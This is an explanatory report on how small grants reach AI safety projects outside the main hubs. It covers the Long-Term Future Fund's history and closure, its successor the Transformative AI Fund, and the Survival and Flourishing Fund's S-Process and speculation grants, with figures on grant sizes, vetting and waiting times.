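# Regranting and small grants for AI safety projects outside the main hubs

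## Why small projects outside the hubs need small grants

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research on how models behave, policy work, and training for people who want to do either. AI companies and governments fund part of it, but many independent organizations depend on philanthropic grants, which have grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts total donations in 2017 at about $9 million. In 2025 one organization, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

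Most of this money comes from a few very rich donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of the budget of Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him as a funder in 2026. Donors on this scale rarely choose individual grants themselves, leaving that to grantmakers who look for projects, judge them and recommend a sum. Coefficient's grantmakers work mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna, and Longview Philanthropy does similar work for a range of wealthy clients.

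Intermediaries raise money from large donors and the public and give it out in smaller grants, sometimes as little as a few hundred dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did this from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Current intermediaries include Manifund, a website where anyone can post a project and ask for money, and BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization.

Most AI safety organizations and most of their funders are in two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London (counting Oxford and Cambridge with London). A non-hub project is one whose team lives and works anywhere else, regardless of the team's nationality or the funder's location. This includes a Berlin group with a Californian backer, but not the project of an Indian researcher who has moved to Berkeley. A small grant here means one below about $150,000, usually to an individual or a new organization. This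 cutoff is rough but close to practice. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, set the same figure as the typical ceiling when it announced the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026.

### How large the grants are

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running digest of who funds AI safety, last updated on November 1, 2026. Its figures for 2025 are below, where the last column is the total divided by the count.

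| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.76 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.16 million | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | about $5.9 million | 144 (projects) | $41,000 |

The LTFF and Manifund together made about a third of these awards with less than 2% of the money.

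The rows are not perfectly comparable. Coefficient's row combines two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general, and its public list omits some large AI grants. About 86% of SFF's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum. The LTFF made unusually few grants in 2025, compared with 100 to 200 a year through 2024. BlueDot is missing because it gave away less than $10,000 in 2025, though it had made more than 1,200 grants by November 2026.

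A few large grants can also inflate the mean. One donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025 in only 17 grants. Without them, Manifund's mean per project falls to roughly $33,000. The mean also depends on whether one counts grants or projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects over the life of one of its programs, which is about $15,400 per grant but $25,400 per project.

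A median would be a better guide to what an ordinary applicant gets, but the bulletin doesn't give one for 2025. In the funders' public grant lists up to about 2024, Coefficient's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its mean was $1.67 million. SFF's median was $100,000 and its mean was $274,000, while the LTFF's median was $25,000. So the typical Coefficient grant is far smaller than the table suggests, though still about ten times the typical LTFF grant. The gap is probably widening, since the grants Coefficient's two funds have listed so far for 2026 average about $3.3 million.

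### Why large funders seldom make small grants

Before paying, a funder has to vet the application, which means checking whether the applicant and the plan merit the money. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An investigator identifies a possible grantee, talks to them and writes a short case for senior staff. If senior staff are interested, the investigator examines the plan in depth and writes a longer case, which managers and leadership must approve. A partner foundation then runs legal checks and pays. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.

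Little of that work shrinks in proportion to the grant. Someone still has to understand the idea, assess the people and write down the reasons, whether the request is for $25,000 or $2 million. The work does vary somewhat with size. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Different Levels of Vetting Based on Grant Size* (2022) treats it as uncontroversial that larger grants should get more scrutiny, but notes that scrutiny has trouble keeping pace with size. At Coefficient, some senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval. But even if a small grant took a quarter of the work of a large one, it would still move far less money per hour of a grantmaker's time.

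That measure matters because grantmakers are scarce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. This is a rough figure, from a 20-minute estimate in a post meant to attract recruits. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, reported regularly seeing proposals there that were plausibly good enough but were rejected or waited a long time, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. As early as 2019, *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding grew, should expand its vetting so that more new organizations could get money.

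The shortage leaves grantmakers little time for small requests. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as expecting a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Moving $30 million would take 17 grants of Coefficient's mean size for 2025, but 1,200 grants of $25,000, or about five every working day.

Grantmakers say much the same. A commenter on *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 LessWrong post, observed that funding one $1 million project is easier than funding five at $200,000. The commenter thought that many of the best early opportunities need only $5,000 or $10,000, enough to write a paper or run a first experiment, and asked how anyone copes with the overhead. The post's author agreed that small opportunities can be great and admitted to doing a poor job of finding them.

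EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. EA Funds was raising money for such grants when it wrote this, but the history of the field gives its argument some support. Hazell cites MATS, now one of the main training programs for AI safety researchers, with cohorts of around 100. MATS began as a student side project, and its first grant from Coefficient, in 2019, was $250,000. That is above the threshold for a small grant, but tiny compared with what Coefficient pays organizations now.

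Coefficient does still accept applications through one standing call, for work that builds up the field, such as courses, events and career advice. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers, describes awards ranging from small grants for individuals to multi-year support, averaging around $300,000. Decisions can take three months. A small research project or a policy pilot does not obviously fit the call.

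More often, large funders vet an intermediary once, give it a large sum and let it handle the small requests. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and in September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient's program of grants for people changing careers.

An intermediary then has to make small grants cheaply, and one way is regranting, in which chosen individuals, called regrantors, each recommend grants on their own from a budget of someone else's money. Manifund's 2025 *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 for experts who look for early projects that need money quickly and that the largest funder might miss. Regranting saves time because there is no committee and the regrantor often already knows the subject or the applicant.

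### Funders that take no unsolicited requests

Even an applicant with a larger plan may be unable to skip the intermediaries, because much of the money is available only by invitation. Funders call the possible grants that reach them, whether through applications, acquaintances or their own search, "deal flow". At the largest funders, it comes mostly from their own search. Coefficient's team identifies most of its grantees directly. In 2025, when it was still Open Philanthropy, it told prospective applicants that it found most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals.

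Other funders are stricter. According to Manifund, this was the position on November 1, 2026:

- The Astralis Foundation, which expected to raise around $100 million in 2026, takes no unsolicited requests.
- The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.
- Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals only in response to its calls, and had no AI safety call open.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose grants start at $100,000, can be reached by email but does not answer most proposals.
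- Longview posts occasional calls and had none open.

Between calls for proposals, Longview's own researchers and its network of experts draw up the longlist from which its investigations begin, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. Its calls are not aimed at small requests either. The most recent, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, closed on July 2, 2026 and was for grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year.

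Intermediaries that regrant money do not always accept open applications. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the program considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated, because FAR.AI had limited capacity to evaluate anyone else.

### What distance adds

Everything so far applies equally to small teams in London and Lagos, but the London team can meet funders without trying. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers look for leads at conferences, circulate calls among groups they know, and read new work and ask its authors what they would do with more money. They check applicants by talking to former close colleagues and neutral experts. If an applicant has worked in a hub, the grantmaker may well already trust those colleagues. A team that doesn't meet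 funders in daily life has to get noticed through its published work or an application form, and the grantmaker may not know its referees either.

It is also harder to tell why a project outside the hubs lacks other funding. Grantmakers worry about adverse selection, the risk that a project is still looking for money because other funders examined it and said no. They can ask around about a well-connected team, but if the team is unknown, there may be nobody who can say whether other funders rejected the project or never saw it. Vetting a non-hub project is therefore likely to take more work than vetting a hub project for a grant of the same size.

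Legal requirements and paperwork also make it harder to fund these projects, though less than one might expect. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment at Coefficient Giving was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, and 40 days for nonprofits abroad. Many new teams are not registered charities, and some donors can give only to charities, so these teams may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and passes it on. Most funders don't restrict applicants by country, but a few do. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, a $5 million program announced in September 2026, accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain.

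Some evidence suggests that big funders don't only back their friends. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post, Coefficient staff write that much of their success in getting large new organizations started came from finding people outside their immediate networks. But large organizations are worth a long search, and a founder outside Coefficient's networks can still live in San Francisco. Astralis is more direct evidence that funders reach beyond the main hubs, since it concentrates on Asia and Europe and has funded the Singapore AI Safety Hub. However, it is one of the funders that take no unsolicited requests, so a team in Asia still has to wait for Astralis to find it.

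### Two claims about small grants

The case for small-grant programs is that they keep projects outside the hubs alive when no other funder would. Manifund argues that regranting seeds new independent organizations and gives them a public record that helps with later fundraising. Its example is Timaeus, a research organization, which it thinks likely raised more from SFF because two regrantors had praised it in public. Manifund made this argument while seeking donations. Testing whether a small grant kept a particular project alive requires knowing how much money the team had when the grant arrived, what it would have done without the grant, and whether and when larger funding followed, since a small grant did not save a project that received a much larger one the same month.

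The case against these programs is that they mostly reach people whom the hubs already know. This is plausible because funders can often make small grants quickly only when they know the applicant. A regrantor who can decide in a day has usually met the applicant or read their work. Applicants' addresses are weak evidence, since someone who lives far from the hubs may have spent a summer on a fellowship in Berkeley or have a former supervisor in London. A better test is to compare the prior ties of applicants who got money with those of applicants who did not. Even if the funded applicants had many more ties, funders might prefer their acquaintances or just have better evidence about them. A team that nobody knows is at the same disadvantage either way, but better vetting would help only if the problem is missing evidence.

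## The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

From 2017 until August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund gave money to individuals and small projects, which could apply without an introduction. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Its broad remit included work against engineered pandemics, but in later years most of its grants concerned AI. When it began, few funders made AI safety grants, and it was among the first to give small sums to individuals. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes an early grant to Nikhil Kunapuli, an independent researcher who used theoretical biology to clarify ideas in AI safety, such as how a system can explore safely.

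### From three rounds a year to an open door

When Asya Bergal joined the Long Term Future Fund as a manager in June 2020, it had five managers and ran three grant rounds a year, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023). In each round, the fund received around 50 applications and granted about $450,000. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. Other funders either had deadlines or accepted a narrower range of work, and Bergal thinks the change brought in good projects that those funders would not have seen.

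It also brought in many more applications. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications funded rose from about 16% to 30%.

Money became scarce after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. More people applied to the fund, and decisions became harder because there was less to give. In the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that the managers raised their bar for funding at the end of 2022. If their ratings were consistent, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. On July 3, 2023, the fund had about $993,000 left, roughly a month's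 spending, and the managers had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still cleared the bar.

That year the fund also gave up grants from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had overlapping staff, including Bergal, and *EA Funds organisational update* explains that both organisations wanted more separation. In place of grants, Open Philanthropy matched small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million. Donors had used up the match by late December 2023.

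### One application, step by step

Applicants filled in an online form. If a request was urgent, they could name a date for the decision and explain why. They could also let the fund share the application with other funders, or ask it to keep a grant private.

The managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak, a step grantmakers call desk rejection. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that passed this step, so it must have desk-rejected about a quarter of all applications.

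Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. The investigator might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact references or consult outside experts. They then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from -5 to +5. Other managers could read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold varied from 2.0 to 2.5 over the years, so a 4 from the investigator and a 0 from one colleague was borderline.

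The same team ran a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), in much the same way. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a threshold of 2.5 to 3 and describes how other reviewers then check approved applications for matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law. Almost all pass, and the grantee then signs the paperwork and gets the money.

Bergal reports that by 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer, although several experts were officially supposed to vote on each grant. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

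The managers generally worked for the fund 3 to 10 hours a week alongside another job. Caleb Parikh (2026), who led the fund in its last years, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as research or running organizations. He argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of a field because they spend too little time doing the work. Without that understanding, it is hard to back a promising idea that other people overlook.

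### What persuaded the managers

The managers rarely estimated a grant's value explicitly, and one of them guessed that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. More often they compared applications with each other. One manager kept a typical borderline grant in mind and, if a new application cost three times as much, asked whether it was better than three of those grants.

The 2023 payout report shows what evidence the fund's managers relied on. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research but backed a $220,000 stipend for a further year because Turner had done good work within that direction. Turner had received three grants of about $30,000 between 2020 and 2022, which gave the fund a record to judge. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work was too dense for Habryka to assess directly, so the case for giving Kosoy $100,000 rested mainly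 on good references and the understanding Kosoy had shown in online conversations.

Evidence like this helps most when the manager already trusts the referees or reads the sites where the applicant writes.

This kind of knowledge was less help to Parikh in judging a $72,827 request from Conjecture, a London AI company, for a two-day workshop in Japan. About 40 people would attend, half of them Japanese AI researchers and entrepreneurs and half alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Parikh felt good about the American and British guests but did not know the Japanese field and found the others harder to judge. Parikh also had doubts about Conjecture's leadership, but approved the grant, partly because there had been very little outreach to strong researchers in Asia and partly because Conjecture had already helped to run similar events. A Tokyo team with the same plan would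 probably have had better contacts in Japan but no such record with the fund.

The managers also published fictionalized versions of applications that they had only just accepted or rejected. Three of the nine on one such list were:

- $6,000 for a researcher with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs
- $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on AI governance, after other funders had paid for the earlier sections
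- $50,000 for a year of community building in Southeast Asia by a group that had grown from 20 active members to more than 250 and had run 10 technical workshops

The managers did not reveal which of these applicants were funded, and they changed the proper nouns, so "Southeast Asia" may stand for somewhere else. All nine applicants had already accomplished a good deal. For example, the weekend researcher had published on neural networks, and the lawyer had advised international bodies. The managers were appealing for donations, so the descriptions probably flatter the applicants. But if they are roughly accurate, someone with a good idea but no track record would have struggled to compete with them.

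### The figures for 2022 and 2023

Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, a mean of about $37,000. They ranged from stipends for a few months of research to $316,000 for the MATS training program. The managers usually offered unproven grantees about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry.

The 37.4% acceptance rate probably covers only applications the managers had decided on. Based on the monthly averages in the payout report, about 1,190 applications arrived in those sixteen months, and 327 is a little over 27% of that. Some of the rest were presumably undecided, withdrawn or on hold. Either way, the fund was not unusually lenient. An Open Philanthropy team that funded community building accepted 25 of 53 applications after desk rejections, close to the fund's 50%.

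Fifty-two of the grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish their grants. These grants averaged about $27,000, so public lists leave out a disproportionate number of small grants. Managers defended the option of anonymity for people early in their careers who did not want a small grant to link them publicly to effective altruism. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from fully checking who received the money or where they lived.

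There is little evidence of what the grants achieved. Bergal, a former chair of the fund, says some look great in hindsight, including those for MATS, the AI safety podcast AXRP and Robert Miles's explainer videos, which the fund supported when other funders doubted the format. These are Bergal's favorites from several hundred grants. In 2023 the managers had little data on what became of people they had paid to study, because they had been making many such grants for only a few years. They were planning evaluations with outside groups.

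### Months of waiting

The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days. The gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited far longer than a month, although the two figures cover different periods and Bergal calls the mean very unstable.

Some of them complained in public. A commenter on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a post about a sister fund, described a four-month wait and unanswered emails at the Long-Term Future Fund. The commenter also knew a couple of others with similar problems. Another person applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing until they asked on a public forum. The fund then apologized for missing the emails. At least one applicant did not know that the fund had put some grants on hold, and only suspected that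 theirs was among them.

Bergal accepted much of the blame and thought the fund's structure was wrong for its workload. The managers had other jobs and no boss at the fund, so nobody could count on them to keep regular hours or track deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse, because managers could no longer set aside one busy stretch per round. Many managers left after a short time, and new ones needed more of the chair's help with each application. By one rough estimate, the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, about three times as many per person as a team at Open Philanthropy that made 350 to 450 with seven or eight.

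A commenter with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that answering within two months is faster than 80% of foundations. Coefficient's investigations can take that long too. But the wait is harder for an individual who has asked for a stipend and often has no other income than for an established charity, which can usually keep paying its staff.

Suppose a researcher leaves a job with two months' living costs saved. The savings will last if the fund answers in 29 days, but if it takes four months, the researcher will have to borrow or find other work after two, and may no longer be free when the grant arrives. In Berkeley or London, that work could be a short contract at another AI safety organization, but in a city with no such employer it will probably be outside the field, and the project may end. EA Funds similarly says of its new fund that people who can't get money in time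 may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job.

In 2023 Bergal strengthened the warning on the application form to encourage people with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well. The warning was honest, but it was least useful to applicants who had come to the fund because they knew of no other funder.

### The pause of 2025

In 2025 the fund made 20 grants worth $1.16 million, about an eighth of what it had given in its busiest twelve months. That count may omit private grants, but they are unlikely to make up the difference.

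Part of the reason was that EA Funds moved from Effective Ventures, a group of charities, to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), with which it merged on July 1, 2025. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* promised that the funds would look much the same from outside, at least in the near term, but applicants faced a pause in grantmaking. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (Nicole S and calebp, 2025) announced that EA Funds would process no new grants in June and July. Requests submitted after May 9 would wait until at least August 1, which meant a delay of at least 83 days for anyone who applied on May 10.

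When grantmaking resumed, EA Funds gave priority to American nonprofits with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status and to charities registered in Britain. It still welcomed other applicants but asked them to allow extra time. On the page with this notice, EA Funds also stated that it usually made grants within 21 days.

This order of priority hurt the people the fund had served best. Individuals and new groups without their own legal entity came last, as did charities registered in countries that did not qualify for priority, such as Kenya or France. EA Funds gave operational reasons for the rule, and there is no sign that it meant to favor the hubs. But a team in San Francisco or London was much more likely to have a qualifying registration, or to know a charity that could apply on its behalf.

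The pause lasted only two months, so it cannot alone explain a fall this large. The slow queue for individuals must have contributed, and the managers were busy elsewhere. A lack of money is a less likely explanation, since the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, more than three times what it gave in 2025.

### Why the managers closed it

Parikh gives several reasons for closing, but warns that other managers may see things differently. The field had changed since 2017, and other funders now ran large programs for technical research, policy work and career changes. The managers also had projects they thought were more valuable than reading applications. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together.

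The most important reason for small projects is legal. Parikh writes that the grants the managers were most excited about often created the most legal risk for CEA. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. A charity that funds another charity can rely on the recipient's own legal duties, but if it funds a person or a company, it must itself ensure that the money serves a charitable purpose and doesn't provide an excessive private benefit.

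In February 2022 the fund gave the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website for betting play money on future events, $200,000 for four months' work. They had not yet decided whether to form a company or a nonprofit, and they later chose a company. A charity's grant that helps to build a company can be awkward, because the founders gain from both the stipend and the value of their shares. A commenter on the payout report asked how the fund made sure that the two together were not too much.

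Unusual grants like these took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh eventually noticed a reluctance to consider projects that would be hard for CEA to handle. Applicants would not have seen this, because the fund was still open to individuals and odd projects even though the person in charge had begun to avoid some of them. Parikh does not criticize CEA's caution and calls it a reasonable tradeoff that others might accept.

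The managers decided against handing the fund to new staff under the old name because donors had trusted particular people's judgment, and a new team would have inherited a reputation it had not earned. They planned to give about three quarters of the remaining money, roughly $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to use the rest to start a new fund.

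### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on August 11, 2026. It keeps what Parikh most wanted to preserve, a well-known place where individuals can apply at any time without an introduction. EA Funds argues that open applications turn up projects no funder would have thought to ask for.

Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and will rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The old fund's grants usually started at $5,000 but were sometimes as small as $1,000. A request like the $6,000 weekend project would now be unusually small.

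The new fund also has a narrower scope, paying for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Within AI, it covers technical research, governance and support for the field, including training. It still accepts applications from individuals, but EA Funds expects much new money to reach AI safety and believes the field has too few organizations to spend it. A person who wants to start a group in Nairobi or São Paulo would therefore suit the fund well. Someone who wants funding for six months of solo research may have a harder time than before, though EA Funds has not announced a preference for organizations.

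The biggest change is in who makes the grant decisions. Lowe Lundin runs the fund full time, and EA Funds was hiring a second full-time grantmaker when the fund launched. Parikh remains as an adviser. Lundin used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, which concentrates on Asia and Europe, so Lundin may know more teams outside the hubs than the old managers did.

Opinions differ on whether full-time staff will choose better. Parikh thinks they are well suited to handling many small applications but less likely to develop deep views. A former manager, replying to Bergal in 2023, wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The manager thought the part-timers had considerable power but little time or support, and that the fund had recruited them from too small a pool. When an applicant is unknown to the fund, the grantmaker's time probably matters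 more than their expertise. A full-time grantmaker has time to call an unfamiliar referee in another time zone, while a researcher with five hours a week may choose the application from someone they have heard of.

The new fund is still part of CEA, so the legal difficulties remain. It still covers grants to individuals and other unusual recipients, and Parikh understands that EA Funds and CEA are working on better ways to handle these grants. If that work fails, the full-time staff will face the same temptation to avoid complicated applicants.

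The fund also has little money for now. It started with about $1 million from its predecessor, enough for about 27 grants at the old mean of $37,000, or six or seven at $150,000. EA Funds is trying to raise much more.

EA Funds says quick, reliable answers are one of its top priorities, but it has declined to promise a specific response time until it can meet one, and it warned that responses would be slower in the first months. It will publish quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause area and grant size, among other things. It has not mentioned a breakdown by country, which would be the simplest way to see how much of the money goes to projects outside the hubs.

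The first report is due before the end of 2026. The fund's page gives no figures yet for grants made or waiting times. Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that advises donors, evaluated the old fund in 2023 and relied on it for its recommendations. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it explains that this judgment does not apply to the new fund because the team and scope are different. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists the new fund as an option for donors but does not yet recommend it. An evaluation is most likely in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

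## Speculation grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, where a small project waited for a single decision, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) considers each successful applicant twice. First, one trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve a quick payment known as a speculation grant. A panel of evaluators then judges the same application in a yearly main round, and its opinion raises or lowers the Speculator's budget for future grants.

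The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, and donors pay for them. It describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, while Dustin Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the 115 awards listed for the 2026 main round. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, runs the process and builds its software.

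The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant totals have grown quickly. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for the last round of 2019 and $19.86 million for the main round of 2024. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and expects to distribute $63.64 million from the 2026 main round, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate. SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each.

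### How the S-Process divides the money

The main round uses the S-Process, short for "simulation process". According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators took part in 2025. Six were generalists, three focused on projects about freedom and three on projects about fairness, though all could support any project.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each application they want to support, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise. Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to direct. They value the first $40,000 for a new group in Nairobi at 90 cents per dollar because it would pay for a pilot, but they value anything beyond that at 20 cents. They value money for an established institute at a steady 60 cents. The software funds the highest-valued dollars first, so the group gets $40,000 and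 the institute gets $60,000.

The funders decide how much money each evaluator should direct. They can change their minds after reading the evaluations, so nobody knows the final budgets until the round ends.

Several evaluators will often want to fund the same project, and simply adding up their gifts would give it too much. Other programs have adopted the S-Process, including Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and, as Manifund notes, Lightcone Commons in 2026. Lightspeed explained how its version dealt with the overlap:

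1. Each evaluator spends their whole budget as if nobody else were giving.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollars, they split the cost and get the rest back.
3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever they would fund next.
4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

In Lightspeed's example, four evaluators each give $1,000 to the same project. The project receives $1,000 rather than $4,000, so each evaluator pays $250 and gets $750 back. If they then choose four different projects, each project gets $750 and nothing is left to refund. If they all choose the same second project, it gets $750 and each evaluator recovers $562.50 for the next step. Either way, the four eventually spend their full $4,000.

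The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes its algorithm slightly differently, with evaluators taking turns to hand out money according to their curves. In both versions, a project can do well with only one enthusiastic supporter, as SFF intends. In 2025, AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, got all of its $200,000 from the three freedom evaluators and nothing from the other nine. A committee that averaged its members' scores might well have rejected it.

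But somebody still has to notice the application. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of that year's evaluators, complains that SFF allowed one hour for a first look at 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The forms were so long that the author, by their own account, probably read none in full, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries. Some evaluators also had trouble expressing their views as curves. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them when the author objected.

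Survival and Flourishing Corp replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals and could divide the work among themselves. The author still considered the decisions moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could do with the same money. However, the first 20 seconds are a serious obstacle for a team that none of the evaluators has heard of, because an evaluator can recognize a familiar name in that time but can hardly understand a new idea.

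### Money before the round

For the main round in 2026, applications closed on April 22 and SFF planned to announce the awards in September. Speculation grants are for projects that need funding sooner.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began making speculation grants in 2022. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes a group of about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, with a combined budget of around $4 million. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, which gives the typical budget as $400,000 and the average as around $500,000. Speculators never receive this money themselves, and each budget is a spreadsheet entry that limits how much a Speculator can recommend.

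A Speculator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can approve a grant without anyone else's agreement, although SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. In principle, this can happen within a week of the request. But there is no deadline, and a Speculator may prefer to wait until the round closes and compare all the applicants. SFF says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month.

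Payment takes longer. Charities typically get the money about 20 working days after approval, but legal checks can add one to three months. At best, an applicant could therefore have the money five weeks after applying. One who waits a month for approval and then faces the longest checks would wait about five months in total, which is as long as the main round takes to reach a decision.

SFF accepts requests all year but advises applicants that their chances are best while a round is open. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, around the deadline for the main round. They may be less attentive to a team that runs out of money in October.

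Applying for a speculation grant takes as much work as applying to the main round because both use the same form. The evaluator who criticized SFF called the form exceptionally long and thought it put off promising projects. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health found it easy by comparison. Survival and Flourishing Corp argues that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take evaluators' attention away from careful ones. This is a reasonable worry when evaluators are already short of time, but the long form burdens small teams most, since a $20,000 request takes as much writing as a $1 million one.

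If a project later wins an award in the main round, SFF deducts the speculation grant from it. If the speculation grant was Y and the round recommends Z in total, the project gets a further max(0, Z − Y), meaning the difference or zero, whichever is larger. Four cases from 2025 show how this works:

| Project | Speculation grant (Y) | Main-round award (Z) | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $30,000 | $336,000 | $306,000 |
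| ILINA Program | $210,000 | $369,000 | $159,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 |

The Secure AI Project kept its full $520,000 although the evaluators thought $383,000 was enough. A speculation grant is thus an advance that the project never has to repay. The only downside SFF mentions is that a poor evaluation reflects badly on both the project and the Speculator.

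### Impact futures

SFF wants Speculators who choose well to have more money to give, so it records an "impact future" for each speculation grant. This entry later adds to the Speculator's budget, based on how highly the grant is valued in the main round.

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. Her budget falls to $150,000. SFF notes that it should deduct $50,000 from Tallinn's next award to Beta, and it records the impact future.

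In the next main round, the evaluators' curves show how much they value the first $50,000 for Beta. SFF scales these values so that the most valuable dollar in the whole round is worth $1, which means a $50,000 grant can never be worth more than $50,000. In the example, the evaluators value it at $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

SFF then adds up the values of all the speculation grants under review. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides this amount by the total value to get a multiplier. Here the multiplier is 3, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is:

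$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

Alice has given away $50,000 and has $49,000 more to give than when she started.

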